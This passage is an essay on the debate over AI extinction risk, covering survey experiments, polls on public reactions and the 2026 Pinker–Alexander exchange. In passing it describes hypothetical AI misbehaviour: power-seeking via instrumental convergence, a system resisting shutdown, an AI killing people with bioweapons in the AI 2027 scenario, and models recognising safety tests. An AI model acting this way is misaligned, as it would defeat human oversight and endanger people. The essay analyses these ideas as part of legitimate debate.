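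In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from its immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. Regardless of the headlines, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

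This is good evidence that people can worry about both. But Stilgoe is mainly concerned about regulation and Korman about how companies handle security, and neither of these depends directly on how worried the public is. A parliament with time for one AI bill a year might still pass the wrong one. To show that this has happened, critics would need to find a measure against fraud or deepfakes that lost time, money or votes to a measure against extinction. Some measures serve both purposes, such as the incident reports discussed in section 8.

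Véliz argues that panic over forecasts increases the risk, since frightened people may freeze or hand power to whoever promises safety. Many governments have used fear this way, but we can only guess whether forecasts of AI extinction have this effect. If they do, that is a reason to announce them carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

### What the concerned say about sceptics

People who are concerned about a risk often say that a critic has not engaged with their arguments. In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker debated AI with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* were sad that Pinker had argued about the subject for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. One quoted his remark about people who imagine that an intelligent tool will develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".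 The argument he was attacking does not depend on such a lust, because power is useful for almost any aim. The complaint is fair because the commenters identified the premise he had missed.

Sceptics make the same complaint. In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that Alexander had grossly misrepresented his case about AI and ignored, among other things, his points about historical reasoning and competition with China.

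The complaint that critics "haven't engaged" with an argument turns into dismissal when no amount of engagement would satisfy the person making it. People who find an argument weak tend to stop reading it (Section 6), but the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration spent weeks on the arguments without changing their minds. Thorstad examined instrumental convergence in detail and still found the case for alarm inadequate (Section 4), so anyone who says he hasn't engaged can't mean that he ignored the argument.

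Some people who worry about existential risks think that sceptics are in denial. In a comment thread on Astral Codex Ten, one reader asked a sceptic called Bugmaster whether he was trying to build an accurate picture of future AI or to "give yourself permission to not worry". Bugmaster answered that he was gently trying to give the alarmists permission to worry *less*, and wished they would talk about present dangers instead of "science-fictional" ones. People avoid frightening thoughts, but some are also drawn to them. Either motive could explain either opinion, so the exchange changed neither person's mind.

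Doubt can also start to look like a moral failing. If you think there is a 20% chance that everyone will die, a famous writer who tells the public not to worry may seem to be endangering lives. It is reasonable to criticise the writer for misstating the other side's argument, since an honest person can correct that, but not for being unconvinced, since nobody can decide to find an argument persuasive.

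Sceptics moralise too. In *AI #189*, published in October 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that opponents of AI safety were relying mainly on personal attacks, especially on effective altruists. Mowshowitz is on one side of the dispute, but the attacks he describes are real. Singal describes critics who discount people worried about AI because many of them belong to an unconventional subculture. He accepts that the subculture is odd, and says that he donates to effective altruist causes and may be biased. But the private lives of its members have no bearing on whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

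For each of these remarks, there is a question that would bring the conversation back to the risk:

| The remark | A question to ask |
| --- | --- |
| "That's science fiction" | Which step of the argument couldn't happen, and why? |
| "It's unfalsifiable" | What do you expect to see by 2030 that the other side doesn't? |
| "It's marketing" | Would the argument be any better if it came from someone with nothing to gain? |
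| "It's a distraction" | Which measure against present harms has it held up? |
| "They haven't engaged" | Which premise have they misunderstood? |
| "They're in denial" | What reasons do they give, and what is wrong with those reasons? |
| "It's irresponsible to doubt this" | What have they said that is false, and would a correction be enough? |

### How the public reacts

Most members of the public have no reputation to defend in this debate, so surveying them can show how people respond to the arguments before they have taken sides. In 2024 AI Impacts, which also ran the survey by Grace and colleagues, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short passages, and then gave a new estimate.

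In the first round, which had about 40 participants, each argument for concern came with a list of counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who became less worried still said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the main round, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

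AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the reversal. That is plausible, because if people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen only about once in 80 tries. But the polls differed in other ways, and nobody randomly assigned people to see the counterarguments. The upward shift in the main round is also weak evidence that the arguments work, because chance would produce a gap at least as large as 20% against 15% about 7% of the time.

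One of the eleven passages was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts describes the polls as small and scrappy, and they are a poor basis for choosing a campaign slogan. They are better evidence that many people have no settled estimate, as the experiment with the 1-in-X format also suggested (Section 2).

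The passage about expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It mentioned 5% as an example of what experts believe, while the median participant had started at 11%, and one reader suggested that people moved towards the experts' number. If so, participants did rely on the experts' credibility when they lacked evidence, and became less worried as a result.

Leaving out the counterarguments may work for an advocate in a single conversation, but the listener will probably hear them later from somebody else, who can add that the advocate hid them.

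The public's reasons for rejecting warnings also differ from those in newspaper columns. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey by Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a second survey, in which 31% disagreed and explained why:

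| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Only about ten people mentioned science fiction, and none of the themes Rethink Priorities listed was about the motives of the people giving the warning. Perhaps accusations of marketing are more common among commentators, who have watched the argument for years, than among ordinary doubters. That would fit the idea that distrust grows with repeated disagreement, though the survey wasn't designed to test that.

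The wording of the statement probably affected the answers. Its mention of pandemics and nuclear war encouraged people to compare AI with them, and some who objected to the comparison still wanted somebody to monitor AI carefully. The answers also date from 2023, when one respondent doubted the danger because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. People who said "not yet" then may have changed their minds, and it would be worth asking them again.

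### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

Pinker has expressed doubts about AI doom since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. On 20 September 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position in a public debate.

Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, joking that he had never been challenged to a duel before and would fire his pistol into the ground. He argued that debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth, and that any bets should be on verifiable predictions. Alexander replied with a long open letter that conceded live debates are bad for seeking truth, so up to this point both had listened and answered.

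They also debated AI. Pinker first argued that people worried about AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point surpass people. He cited a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. He also recalled a spoof paper's argument that no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, although a cruise ship is larger than a person.

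This is a strong reply to the claim that we can't sensibly call one AI system smarter than another. But the test scores don't show how much a very intelligent machine could discover without waiting for experimental results, which was the other half of Pinker's argument. Alexander takes that problem seriously in *My AI Opinions*, where he lists the need for practical tinkering as a reason even a superintelligent AI might not speed up technology as much as some people expect.

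Pinker also argued that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's Chinese report on his letter, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down, so their policies are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests.

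Both men then turned to each other's record. Alexander reviewed doubts Pinker had expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about whether AI would keep improving. In the 2022 discussion, Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that larger models would have similar trouble. GPT-4 solved such problems easily, and by the time Alexander replied, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. IT之家 reports that Pinker had already admitted in his letter to underestimating language models. That mistake is a good reason to trust him less about the pace of AI progress, but a weaker reason to trust him less about extinction. As section 6 showed, people can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still have separate reasons for doubting that it would kill everyone.

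On 23 November Pinker examined Alexander's record in turn, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI system kills nearly everybody with biological weapons. Pinker jokes that the authors' most likely year, 2027, is only about six weeks away. It is fair to hold Alexander to a scenario he published. But in the passage Pinker quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030, so 2027 can't have been the authors' most likely year for extinction and must refer to an earlier stage of the story. The joke depends on the same kind of mistake about dates that newspapers had made with Hubinger's estimate.

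The dispute about character went worst. On X, Alexander had accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. Pinker denied that this was his main contribution. He apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity. But he still called most doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the one in which a machine turns human bodies into paperclips, and added that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

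That distinction is sound, but Pinker hasn't always kept to it. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that the people who worry about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He meant the habit of building long chains of doubtful assumptions. This is a serious criticism that readers can test against the arguments, but the remark about membership gives them nothing to test.

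Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He said it would be satisfying to read Pinker's words to him on a stage, ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence and watch him squirm. Much of this is comedy, and Pinker had introduced the joke about the duel. But while Pinker could correct a mistaken forecast in a sentence, and apparently did, he could hardly agree that he was dishonourable. He used the taunt as the title of the first section of his November essay.

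According to Robbins's satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), the same essay dismissed Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". Alexander can't derive his figure from counted cases or a tested model. But calling a scenario preposterous is also a judgement about how likely it is, and Pinker has no tested model for that either.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*, Alexander wrote that he didn't feel the two of them had made progress, but that this might be his own bias. He wondered whether they would have to keep answering each other with 10,000-word essays forever, and asked his readers for advice.

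Two questions might have been more useful to them. The first is how much AI shortens work that depends on experiments. Alexander gives an even chance that, within ten years of AI that can do most knowledge work, an AI with its own laboratories and factories could make a century of progress in a year. Pinker thinks the need for experiments is a basic limit. They could each forecast how long it will take in 2030 to get from a new idea to a working drug or battery. If that time has hardly changed by then, Alexander should expect people to have longer to respond, and if it has fallen sharply, Pinker has one less reason to be calm.

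The other question is whether careful engineering works better or worse as AI systems become more capable. An independent evaluator could test successive models with their normal safeguards on and record how often they pursue aims nobody gave them and how long the fixes last. If the failures become rarer and stay fixed, Alexander should worry less, though he could reasonably ask whether the models had recognised the tests. Pinker should worry more if the failures become more common despite careful work. He had asked for bets on verifiable predictions, and the two could bet on either question.
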